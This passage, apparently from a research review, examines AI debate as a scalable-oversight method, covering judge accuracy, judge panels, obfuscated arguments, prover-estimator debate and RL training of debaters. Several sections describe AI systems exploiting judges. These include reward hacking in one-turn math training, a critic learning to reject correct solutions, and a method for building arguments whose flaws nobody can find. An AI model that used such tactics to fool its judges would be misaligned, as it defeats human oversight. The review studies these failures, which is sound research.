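Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline are statistically significant at the 5% level. Claude Sonnet 4 also became less accurate after consultancy, falling from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = 0.041), so it may be easy to talk out of correct answers in either format.

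Most of these models had probably learned the relevant facts in training, so the debaters had little to teach them. Even after its decline, Claude Sonnet 4 was right much more often than the people. The results therefore suggest that people learned more from the debates than the models did, but not that people are better judges.

Two of the small models were strongly biased toward the first argument, which their averages don't show. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the correct argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. In the 2025 study, the second speaker had the advantage instead, so researchers can't use the position bias measured in one tournament to correct another.

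To imitate judges who begin with a mistaken view, the researchers also instructed AI judges to hold either the correct or the incorrect general belief. When the models were told to hold the incorrect belief, accuracy after debate fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 16.7% to 5.6% for GPT-5.2, but rose from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among people who actually held the incorrect belief, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. The comparison is imperfect because a model may treat changing its answer as disobeying its instructions, although the instructions allowed it to change its view for strong enough reasons.

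Confidence was also a better sign of accuracy in human judges than in AI judges. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, human judges were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate, and 74.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 75. AI judges told to hold an incorrect belief were usually more confident in wrong answers than in correct ones. Giving more weight to confident verdicts could therefore improve ratings based on human judges but worsen ratings based on some AI judges.

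No experts checked the study's statements, which is a weakness. For example, the researchers counted it as true that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, but a well-informed judge might dispute that.

### Panels of judges

Using several judges should reduce the effect of one judge's mistakes. Carro and colleagues grouped human judges who had read the same debate into panels of three. By majority vote, these panels were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes counted in proportion to confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = 0.028 for both increases). Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

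Among AI judges, panels of seven were not reliably more accurate than panels of three. The researchers also tested how AI judges influenced one another. They told some members of each panel to hold the correct general belief and others the incorrect one, then had them discuss the debate. The table shows how often judges in the minority changed their answers:

| Panel | Had the correct belief and gave up the correct answer | Had the incorrect belief and adopted the correct answer |
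|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges from a mix of models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges from a mix of models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, wrong positions seem to have been more persuasive than correct ones. If that were generally true, it would count against the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the difference in three-judge panels was not statistically significant, and judges with the incorrect belief may just have followed their instructions more stubbornly.

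Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006), while the accuracy of uniform ones went from 50.9% to 48.1%. The contrast between the two types of panel was significant with seven judges (p < 0.001) but not with three (p = 0.21). The mixed panels also had varied demographic descriptions, so the choice of models may not fully explain the difference. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree on a verdict lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022).

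These results matter for tournaments that use panels of AI judges, because copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes. Awuni and colleagues also found that changing which model families were on a panel changed 18.5% of outcomes, compared with a panel that represented all four families equally. A mixed panel can avoid favoring one family, but it can also produce the cycles of Condorcet's paradox.

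### Judges with strong opinions

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used claims about COVID-19, a subject many people have strong feelings about. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 skeptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

Two copies of GPT-4o debated whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical ones. The researchers selected 121 claims with answers based on scientific papers. Debaters could cite web pages, including unreliable ones that supported the wrong answer, and judges could question them in each of three rounds. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies:

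| Human judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream judges and skeptics. Rahman and colleagues emphasize a 15.2-point benefit for mainstream judges, but this is the difference between their accuracy after debate and after consultancy. About half of it comes from consultants making them less accurate. Among skeptics, the difference between the two formats was 4.7 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

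The comparison may also favor debate because of how the researchers chose the judges. All 68 people took part in consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, partly based on how thoughtful their earlier work was. This matters less for the 7-point improvement, which compares the same judges before and after each debate.

The researchers then gave GPT-4o descriptions of their participants, including age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19, and told it to judge as the person described. After debate, it was right 78.5% of the time when the debaters also knew the description and 77.3% when they didn't. Without a description, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B was right 70.7% of the time, both close to the 70.1% for people.

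GPT-4o and the human judges were similarly accurate but often reached different verdicts. Without a description, GPT-4o agreed with the human judge in 67.9% of debates. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time would agree 58% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. With a description, GPT-4o was more accurate but agreed with the human judge slightly less often, in 66.1% of debates. The descriptions seem to have made GPT-4o better at judging these claims without making its verdicts more like those of the people described.

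Rahman and colleagues repeated the experiment with 184 claims about climate change, using only AI judges. Lone consultants again raised judges' accuracy when they were right and lowered it sharply when they were wrong, while accuracy after debates varied less. GPT-4o was still sensitive to whether the correct debater spoke first. About 80% of the climate claims were true, so a judge could score well by accepting most of them.

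### Can AI judges replace people?

*Debatable Intelligence* (2025) is the closest test of whether AI judges can rank debaters as people do. It compared language models' scores for debate speeches with human scores. On individual speeches, some models agreed with the human annotators about as well as a typical annotator did. An earlier study, *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024), also found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 comparable to human evaluators, though with several biases.

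The models judging speeches in *Debatable Intelligence* gave lower scores than people did and separated strong speeches from weak ones more sharply. They also ranked the sources of the speeches differently than people did. Lower scores for everyone would not affect an Elo rating. Sharper distinctions could exaggerate the gaps between debaters, and a different ranking could put the wrong debater first.

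People also often disagree with one another, which limits how closely any judge can match them. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates compared legal arguments written by AI models and agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, when about 90 would be expected by chance. Both still rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate overall, as the AI judges did. This suggests that judges can agree on a clear winner even when they disagree on many individual pairs.

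*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports similar disagreement about which arguments are persuasive. Pairs of people agreed 56% of the time, while an AI judge agreed with the human majority 72% of the time. A majority is easier to agree with, because its vote is less erratic than one person's opinion. Even so, the AI judge clearly responded to some of the same qualities as people.

Ratings from AI judges are therefore a reasonable way to separate strong debaters from weak ones if researchers show both orders, control length and use judges from several model families. They cannot safely replace human ratings when debaters are close, since family preference alone can account for about 47 points. Larger gaps can also mislead. In Khan and colleagues' study, two debaters were 139 points apart, but human judges were about equally accurate with either one. AI judges also cannot settle whether debate makes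 people more accurate, because in Carro and colleagues' study human accuracy rose but the accuracy of most AI judges did not.

Researchers can check AI ratings by asking people to judge some of the same debates, but detecting small errors takes many verdicts. An 80% chance of detecting a 6.7-point distortion in one close match would require about 440 human verdicts. Khan and colleagues collected 953 in their main human experiment, enough to check two of the 40 matches in their tournament.

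## Is persuasive skill itself what makes judges more accurate?

In the reading-comprehension experiments, judges were more accurate when they heard higher-rated debaters. A developer who trains debaters to win assumes further that making a debater more persuasive will make its judge more accurate. But ratings and accuracy could rise together for other reasons. For example, a model that reads a story more carefully will find better passages, which both win debates and inform the judge. If that explains the pattern, improving only the debater's rhetoric would not make the judge more accurate.

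### Twenty debaters from four models

The 20 debaters in Khan and colleagues' study came from only four models, and an invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose ten debaters built from one model have ratings near 100, and judges are right about 75% of the time with them. Ten others, built from a weaker model, have ratings near −60, and judges are right about 62% of the time with them. Within each group, ratings typically vary by 10 points and accuracy by one percentage point, with no relation between the two. The correlation between rating and accuracy across all 20 debaters is still 0.98.

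Having few models also makes it harder to rule out chance. To be statistically significant at the 5% level, a correlation would have to reach 0.44 with 20 independent debaters and 0.95 with four. The threshold for this experiment is somewhere in between, because versions of the same model are related but not identical.

Both the ratings and the accuracy figures also came from GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts, so a debater that suited this judge could do well on both measures without helping another judge much. The relation between ratings and accuracy held with two other AI judges too, but each judge again supplied both numbers. The small experiment with human judges was a stricter test because it compared AI judges' ratings with people's accuracy. The ratings only partly predicted how accurate people were.

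### Keeping the model the same

Judges became more accurate as debaters chose from more drafts. Each debater's drafts all came from the same model, so general ability can't explain the improvement. This is the best evidence that selecting for persuasion improves accuracy, though it comes from only two models.

We can't tell from this result what made the selected drafts more useful. They contained more verified quotations on average, so selection had changed the evidence as well as the writing. To measure the effect of rhetoric alone, researchers would have to keep each side's quotations fixed and rewrite everything around them. Liu and colleagues came close to this with their rewritten detective-story debates. The changes swayed people toward a side that was wrong half the time.

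Reedi and colleagues also kept the model the same, but they widened the range of ratings by including deliberately inept instructions. In a run with 100 questions, these instructions averaged below 300, while those based on reason rose above 750.

Their comparison of two goals is more informative because they changed only what the tournament rewarded. Instructions selected for persuasion lost less accuracy on new questions than instructions selected for helping the judge. The drop was up to 13.94% smaller, but partly because the persuasion instructions had started with lower accuracy on the old questions.

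### What the correlation depends on

A little algebra shows when higher-rated debaters will have a larger correct-side advantage. Let C and I be a debater's ratings for defending correct and incorrect answers, and treat the aggregate rating as their average. Across any group of debaters,

covariance of aggregate rating and advantage = (variance of C − variance of I) / 2

The relation is therefore positive only if debaters differ more in how well they defend correct answers than in how well they defend incorrect ones. For example, if three debaters have correct ratings of 0, 100 and 200, and all have an incorrect rating of −50, their advantages are 50, 150 and 250, so the highest-rated debater also has the largest advantage. If all three instead have a correct rating of 200, and incorrect ratings of −50, 50 and 150, the highest-rated debater has the smallest advantage.

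The first pattern is likely when all the models are similarly bad at lying. The second could arise when some models lie readily and others concede. So the positive relation in the 2024 experiment may depend partly on the models having had similar honesty training.

### Where the correct side's advantage comes from

One possible reason judges become more accurate is that they have evidence they can trust, such as the verified quotations in the reading-comprehension debates. Khan and colleagues found that weaker debaters used more fake quotations. Those debaters might have won more often if nobody had checked the quotations.

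Another possible source is an opponent who can point out errors. A third is training, which may have made the models fluent when they argue honestly and awkward when they don't. The judge's own knowledge can also favor the correct side, but probably did little in these debates, since GPT-4-Turbo did no better than guessing without help. These explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen to the advantage:

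| Source of the advantage | If debaters lie willingly | If nobody can check the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy evidence | Mostly remains, though liars may quote more selectively | Disappears |
| An opponent who exposes errors | Remains if the opponent can find the error and explain it | Shrinks, because the judge has one debater's word against the other's |
| Training in honesty | Disappears | Remains while models are reluctant to lie |
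| The judge's own knowledge | Remains unless liars can talk the judge out of it | Remains |

Evidence matters, since judges became less accurate when Khan and colleagues removed the quotations. The effect of persuasive skill also seems to depend on whether there is an opponent. When arguments were chosen from more drafts, judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate with a lone consultant. Rahman and colleagues' AI judges were also easier to mislead when a wrong adviser had no opponent.

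The opponent may help mainly by presenting the other side's evidence. AI judges reached their highest accuracy after one or two rounds, and in the first round neither debater could rebut the other because they wrote at the same time.

The evidence about training is less direct. GPT-4-Turbo's drafts for wrong answers varied more in their predicted chance of winning than its drafts for correct answers did. Many of the drafts for wrong answers were poor, and selection discarded them. A model trained to deceive might write fewer poor drafts.

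### Arguing against one's own view

A debater defending a wrong answer isn't lying if it thinks the answer is right. Carro and colleagues (2025) therefore compared how well models argued for and against the answers they gave when simply asked. They began with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked GPT-o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each question several times and then reworded it. They dropped any question for which a model's answer changed with the wording, which left 145.

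Each model debated all the others in three turns of about 200 words, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. When the debaters wrote simultaneously, GPT-o3 was rated 111, Claude Sonnet 4 13, GPT-4o −35 and Gemini −88. All four were rated higher when they defended their prior views than when they opposed them. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

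The judge's own opinions could also explain this result. In the simultaneous debates, Haiku gave 24 verdicts on each dilemma, with the models swapping sides. On average, 84.5% of those verdicts favored the same side, compared with about 58% if the verdicts had been random. When debaters took turns, the average was 85.9% of 12 verdicts, compared with about 61% for random verdicts. The better model in each simultaneous pairing won an average of 64% of the time, so the verdicts depended more on which side was being defended than on which model defended it.

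Haiku may often have already shared the debaters' own views. The researchers kept only dilemmas on which all four models gave steady answers, and some were easy, such as whether a judge should accept a bribe. A model that defended its own view might then have won because Haiku already agreed, or because that side had the better case. Asking Haiku for its opinion before the debates would have helped separate these possibilities, and the researchers suggest measuring judges' prior views in future work.

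A separate comparison makes awkwardness a less likely explanation. The researchers showed GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments by the same model on the same dilemma, one for the model's prior view and one against it, without saying which was which. GPT-5-chat more often judged the argument against the model's view to be clearer and more relevant. The arguments against the model's view also tended to cite more evidence. If training had made the models clumsy at defending views they didn't hold, those arguments should have been worse.

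Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and so lead to more elaborate arguments. The less obvious side of a dilemma may also need more explanation. Either way, the models lost more often when they made arguments that GPT-5-chat rated more highly, which is consistent with the judge already leaning toward the other side. But GPT-5-chat may have had preferences of its own, and it rated single arguments instead of whole debates.

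The models also readily argued against their own views. Before the turn-based debates, the researchers let one model choose its side and described the judge as someone likely to disagree with it, such as a vindictive person who favors vigilante justice. Models then switched sides much more often than when they had no description of the judge. The actual judge, Haiku, had instructions to be objective, so models that switched were writing for a different judge from the one they had and may have lost some debates as a result.

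In those debates, GPT-o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had nearly the same rating when they defended their own views, but GPT-o3 had a higher overall rating because it was better at arguing against its own views. The sincere side therefore had a smaller advantage with the higher-rated of these two models, the reverse of the pattern in the reading-comprehension debates. Four models are too few to show a general trend, but a high rating can reflect skill at defending views a model doesn't hold.

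Taking turns also made opponents a weaker check on each other. The second speaker, who usually had the advantage, got an extra chance to attack, and its opponent could not answer its final speech.

### Flaws that nobody can find

An opponent can protect the judge from a flawed argument only by finding the flaw. The main theoretical objection to debate is that the opponent may be unable to do so if the argument is obfuscated, meaning that neither side can locate its flaw. Barnes and Christiano describe a general way to build such arguments.

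The dishonest debater picks a smaller claim that is probably true if its answer is right, but has only about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that this claim is true and supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way, and repeats this many times. If the answer is wrong, some of these claims are probably false, but the debater never has to find out which.

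The honest opponent can reply only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and a dishonest opponent can make the same complaint about a sound argument. If an argument has 100 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that they are all right is only 37%. If just one of the 100 steps is false, ten random checks would find it only 10% of the time, so checking a few steps hardly helps the judge. In the honest arguments Barnes and Christiano examined, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about the final steps to favor the right side. They thought this requirement was probably unreasonable.

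Greater skill might therefore eventually stop helping, or even make judges less accurate. A better liar could build a longer argument, while the honest debater might need an impossible amount of computation to find the flaw. Debates about short stories barely test this, because each side has only three short turns and software checks the quotations. In an online discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Irving said experiments since the original debate proposal had been too weak in various ways to detect the problem.

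### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* frees the opponent from having to find the false step. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller claims. The estimator, Bob, estimates how likely each is to be true, alone and in combination with the others. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach a question simple enough for a person to judge. Alice gains points when she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's errors and loses them when she is wrong.

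Suppose Alice supports a false answer with ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can give each claim a 90% chance of being true and still say that all ten cannot be true. If Alice picks a claim at random and says that Bob's estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the other time, so on average she gains nothing. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to choose the false claim himself, with a one in ten chance of getting it right.

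But a dishonest Bob could give the same estimates when all ten claims are true. Alice would then gain only 0.1 points, even though Bob had rejected a correct answer. The protocol therefore works well only if Alice can find a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change when Bob is slightly wrong about each part. Suppose Alice claims that most papers in a field support a finding, and two thirds of them do. To deny this, Bob must give at least a 25% chance that one of those supporting papers doesn't support the finding. Alice can pick that paper and gain at least 0.25 points.

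An argument is stable with number ρ if Bob's chance of error on the whole is at most ρ × ε whenever his chance of error on each part is at most ε. In the example with papers, ρ is 4, and for an argument that needs ten separate claims to be true, it is 10. Training on an argument with *d* levels takes on the order of ρ^d debates to produce a useful signal. With five levels, that is roughly 1,000 debates when ρ is 4 and 100,000 when it is 10. Three researchers found an error in the main theorem, and a July 2026 revision then corrected the definition of stability.

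If Alice has only fragile arguments, Bob can still defeat her false claims on average, but the protocol will also reject true claims that she can't support stably. The proof assumes that an honest Alice can answer all the smaller questions and that the human judges the last one correctly. Bob also needs somewhat more computation than Alice, and the amount grows exponentially with the number of claims in each step, so Alice can use only a few per step.

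The two debaters must also be about equally capable, as in the original proposal. In the online discussion, Irving said a stronger or very different Alice might make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against.

Barnes praised the mathematics in the same discussion but did not think the protocol solved her original examples. She had always thought the hard part was telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, since a judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that looks suspicious. She also acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Researchers still don't know how often stable arguments exist for questions people care about.

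In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, under these rules on questions about long texts. The 1-billion-parameter prover hardly changed during training, and its estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims had little to do with the main one, and the estimates were all close to 50%.

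Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, not merely to the models' small size. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because models that can't break a claim into relevant parts may not be able to play the game at all. They also did not test whether a debater could hide a flaw, and they acknowledge that the result doesn't refute the theory.

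## What happens when AI systems are trained to win?

Most of these experiments used ready-made models that nobody had trained to win debates. Choosing among their drafts selects only weakly for persuasiveness. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many arguments, a judge scores them, and training makes arguments like the high-scoring ones more likely. After enough rounds, the model may write arguments that it would almost never have written at the start.

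Training is a harder test than comparing models because a model in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge rewards useful evidence but also rewards some feature that has nothing to do with the answer. If ready-made models differ mostly in how well they find evidence, the ones that win most will also leave the judge best informed. But a model trained against this judge will improve whichever is easier to improve. If that is the irrelevant feature, the model's rating will rise while the judge learns nothing more. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model earns more reward without getting better at the task.

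### Training on short stories

The AI company Anthropic made the first attempt to train language models this way. Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes debaters built from Claude 2 that argued about QuALITY stories the judge could not read. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's. The winner's reward was the gap between the judge's scores for the two answers, and the loser's was the negative of that gap. The judge was trained at the same time on the correct answers to 1,586 questions.

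After 50 training steps, the debaters had higher Elo ratings, and choosing the best of several drafts raised them further. On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge trained without seeing any arguments stayed at about 67%. But these figures compare earlier and later versions of the judge. Radhakrishnan plotted accuracy against the debaters' ratings and found no strong relation, but thought the models might not yet be capable enough to show one.

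Arnesen, Rein and Michael found a positive relation a year later, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They used the same kind of question and a small open model, Llama 3 8B, which first learned to imitate human and GPT-4 debaters. Their judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts, partly because the ordinary version agreed with lone consultants 72% of the time. They kept the judge fixed while the debaters trained.

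On each of its turns, the debater wrote two alternative speeches. The researchers continued the debate from each one and recorded the judge's final confidence in the debater's answer. They then used the Bradley–Terry model to decide how strongly the debater should prefer one speech to the other:

target preference for speech 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−7 × (confidence after speech 1 − confidence after speech 2)))

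If the first speech led to 70% confidence and the second to 50%, the target was an 80% preference for the first. If they led to 52% and 50%, the target was only about 53%, so small differences had little influence.

The fully trained debater beat the version that had only learned by imitation 82.5% of the time. When each debater argued against a copy of itself, judges were 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained one (p < 0.000001). That difference is about 17 of the 433 test questions, so the p-value was probably calculated from several debates on each question and may overstate the certainty. Training consultants in the same way raised the share of verdicts they won from 36% to about 50%, but judges became no more accurate.

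The gain of 4 percentage points in accuracy is small compared with the gain in persuasiveness. An 82.5% win rate normally implies a lead of 269 Elo points, although this exaggerates the lead here because each contest combined verdicts from both sides of a question. With accuracy in the high 70s, a gain of 4 percentage points requires the advantage of arguing the correct side to grow by only about 40 Elo points. Most of what the debater learned must therefore have helped it defend wrong answers as well as correct ones.

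Some of what the trained model learned was clearly useful to the judge, since its speeches contained 96% more quoted words. Arnesen and colleagues also had an untrained GPT-4o judge models from different stages of training. The win rates it gave debaters correlated at 0.98 with the original judge's, compared with 0.51 for consultants. The consultants had apparently learned more tactics that worked only on the judge they trained against. However, both judges were OpenAI models and could share some weaknesses.

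Refutation seems to have contributed little to judges' accuracy. Judges were right 68% of the time with a lone consultant and 72% when the researchers combined separate verdicts on two consultants, one arguing for each answer. Accuracy was 75% when the judge read both consultants together and 77% in debates. Judges were as accurate in single-turn debates, where neither side could reply, as in debates with two turns.

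### Rewarding persuasion or truth

Researchers who want accurate judges could reward debaters directly for accuracy whenever the answers are known. In 2025, Reedi and colleagues compared the goals of winning and accuracy by evolving debaters' instructions, a milder form of optimization that leaves the model unchanged.

In the persuasion tournaments, each set of instructions had an ordinary Elo rating. In the truth tournaments, two sets of instructions formed a team, and the question was in effect their opponent. The researchers gave each question a difficulty rating and used Elo's formula to predict the judge's chance of answering correctly from the gap between the team's rating and the question's.

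They then measured how much accuracy dropped between the questions used for selection and new ones. Reedi's bachelor's thesis, *Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization*, gives the drops for three sizes of model, measured in billions of parameters. The table shows how many percentage points smaller the drop was with persuasion:

| Questions used for selection | 7 billion | 32 billion | 72 billion |
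|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.9 | 1.8 | 9.7 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 1.9 | −3.7 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 0.6 | −1.6 | 3.2 |

Persuasion had the smaller drop in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and Reedi counts 8 of these as statistically significant. But this measure favors persuasion. Selection for persuasion never used the correct answers, so there was no reason to expect higher accuracy on the old questions than on new ones. The drop would be near zero even if the debaters had learned nothing useful from the instructions. Accuracy on new questions is a better comparison, and persuasion often did at least as well as truth there.

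### A problem-solver and its critic

In the experiments on stories, the researchers told debaters which answer to defend. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which a Google DeepMind team published in August 2026, describes a game in which the first player chooses its own answer. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge's verdict provides the reward.

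The first player, Alice, solved a competition mathematics problem, and the judge decided whether her final answer was correct. In the one-turn version, the judge saw only her solution. In the two-turn version, a critic, Bob, responded to it, and in the three-turn version Alice then replied to Bob. Alice and Bob were the same model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, with different instructions. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. It voted eight times on each solution, and if six votes favored Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

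The team used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in a comparison run that rewarded Alice directly for correct answers. That run gave a rough upper limit on what training on the judge's verdicts could achieve.

To detect reward hacking, the researchers tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, or MCC. It is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth and −1 if every verdict is wrong. Let *TP* be the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, *TN* the wrong solutions it rejects, *FP* the wrong solutions it accepts and *FN* the correct solutions it rejects. Then

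MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

An invented example with 70 correct and 30 wrong solutions shows why this is more revealing than accuracy:

| | Before reward hacking | After reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 65 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 10 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Share of all solutions accepted | 75% | 94% |
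| Judge accuracy | 85% | 74% |
| MCC | 0.63 | 0.29 |

The judge is still right in 74% of cases because most solutions are correct. But its approval has become a poor sign that a solution is correct, while Alice's reward has gone up.

In the one-turn version, Alice's reward kept rising while the MCC fell steadily, and her accuracy on new problems peaked early and then declined. She had learned to exploit the judge. With Bob as critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy remained near its peak.

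Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with a critic and 77.3% when Alice trained on the correct answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last. The team calculated a 99.87% probability that the two-turn version was better than the one-turn version, but concedes that this is too high because the calculation treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent. The team did three training runs without a critic, four with a critic and only one with the correct answers.

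Avoiding the later decline matters more than the 2-point gain. A developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method whose accuracy then collapses is hard to use safely. But some of the stability may come from slower learning. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter when training two players, and only about half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems.

With a weaker judge, which couldn't reason before its verdict, the MCC and Alice's accuracy stayed higher with three turns than with two, and higher with two than with one. With three turns, Alice was nearly as accurate as she was with two turns and the normal judge. The weaker judge's MCC started lower than the normal judge's but fell at a similar rate, so the team suspects that the rate of decline matters more than the starting level.

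The researchers also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. With training, Alice's accuracy still eventually peaked at about the same level as without the instruction. This is a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to change than one given a misleading instruction.

### When the critic exploits the judge

Bob has a reason to exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit on his critiques, he soon won nearly every contest, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The main results depend on limits of 50 to 150 words, which can also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle mistake. Even with the limits, the researchers found Bob trying to exploit the judge. They think debate training will lead players to do this unless developers restrict them.

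Another experiment shows why honest persuasion may be hard to learn. The researchers kept Alice fixed and trained Bob with the correct answers. He learned to label her solutions reasonably well when they rewarded him for correct labels, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the right verdict.

*RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer case of a critic exploiting the judge. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on difficult problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. Solutions became more accurate in every version of the training. Two versions with a critic ended up between training with no critic and training on the correct answers, as they had predicted.

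In the longer of the two debates, though, the judge's accuracy dropped sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened more slowly with a stronger judge. The researchers mostly blame the rules, which rewarded the critic only for rejections and let it speak last.

Solutions probably continued to improve even as the judge got worse because the training method compares each solution's reward with the average for other attempts at the same problem. Suppose 60% of solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 10% of the correct ones and 2% of the wrong ones. The judge is then right only about 45% of the time, which is worse than chance. But a correct solution is still five times as likely as a wrong one to earn a reward, so the model learns to solve problems.

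Judge accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to what the trained model will do. In its post on the same experiments, the DeepMind team says it would keep only Alice's first answer when the model is in use. From this point of view, a dishonest Bob is acceptable if his attacks make Alice's answers better. People who want to learn from the debate itself would still need honest critiques.

Wells and colleagues urge caution about their results. They ran each version only once, put more effort into the instructions for debate than into those for training without a critic, and did not test a critic that stays fixed. Other researchers disagree about whether training the critic matters. In the DeepMind team's early trials, a fixed critic was no better than none. But Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) found in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* that selecting solutions against a fixed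 critic worked about as well as optimizing both sides.

### Errors that don't average out

A judge's random mistakes are less of a problem than systematic ones, because training uses thousands of verdicts and random mistakes tend to cancel out. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk on the theory of debate, argues that debaters can exploit systematic errors by steering the argument toward the judge's blind spots.

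Suppose a debate comes down to one small question, and the judge would answer 95% of such questions correctly. If that question is picked at random, the judge is wrong 5% of the time. But if a dishonest debater can choose among 20 unrelated questions, there is a 64% chance that the judge would get at least one of them wrong. A judge that does well on an ordinary test could therefore fail badly against debaters trained to find its mistakes.

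People make systematic errors too. In the detective-story debates by Liu and colleagues, 196 of the judgments with written explanations came from debates in which one side's argument appealed to a known bias. Judges chose that side 62% of the time, though it was wrong in half of the debates overall. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, also treats such errors as a weakness of debate and looks for rule changes that would reduce the damage.

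Voudouris suggests juries as a partial remedy. Three jurors who are each right 80% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated, reach the right majority verdict 90% of the time. But if a shared bias leaves each juror only a 40% chance of being right on some question, adding jurors makes the majority less likely to be right, from 35% with three jurors to 29% with seven.

Carro and colleagues tested panels of AI judges, and their results fit this prediction, since seven copies of one model were no more accurate than three. Nobody had trained the debaters in that study to look for the judges' weaknesses, so the results show how panels handle ordinary arguments and may make panels look safer than they are.

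### What safe rating curves would look like

Training for persuasiveness improves judge accuracy only while the debater's correct rating rises faster than its incorrect rating. An aggregate rating can't show whether this is happening. In this invented training run, it rises throughout:

| Stage of training | Correct rating | Incorrect rating | Aggregate rating | Judge accuracy in self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
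| Start | 40 | −40 | 0 | 61% |
| Middle | 200 | 60 | 130 | 69% |
| End | 280 | 220 | 250 | 59% |

A researcher who stopped training midway would conclude that persuasiveness helps judges. By the end, the debater is barely improving at defending correct answers but is still getting better at defending wrong ones. This kind of reversal happened in practice in the one-turn mathematics experiment, where accuracy rose and then fell while the reward kept growing. The debater's advantage when defending correct answers therefore has to last as long as training continues, and a good start is not enough evidence that it will.

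Researchers have to measure these ratings against earlier versions of the debater, because two equal copies each win half their contests, however much both improve. The DeepMind team compared versions from different points in training. Alice seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training and Bob after about 25%, and there were no clear cycles in which newer versions lost to much older ones.

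The gap between the two ratings should also appear with judges not used in training. If it grows only with the training judge, the debater may have learned that judge's peculiarities. A similar gap with other judges is reassuring but not conclusive, since they may share the training judge's blind spots.

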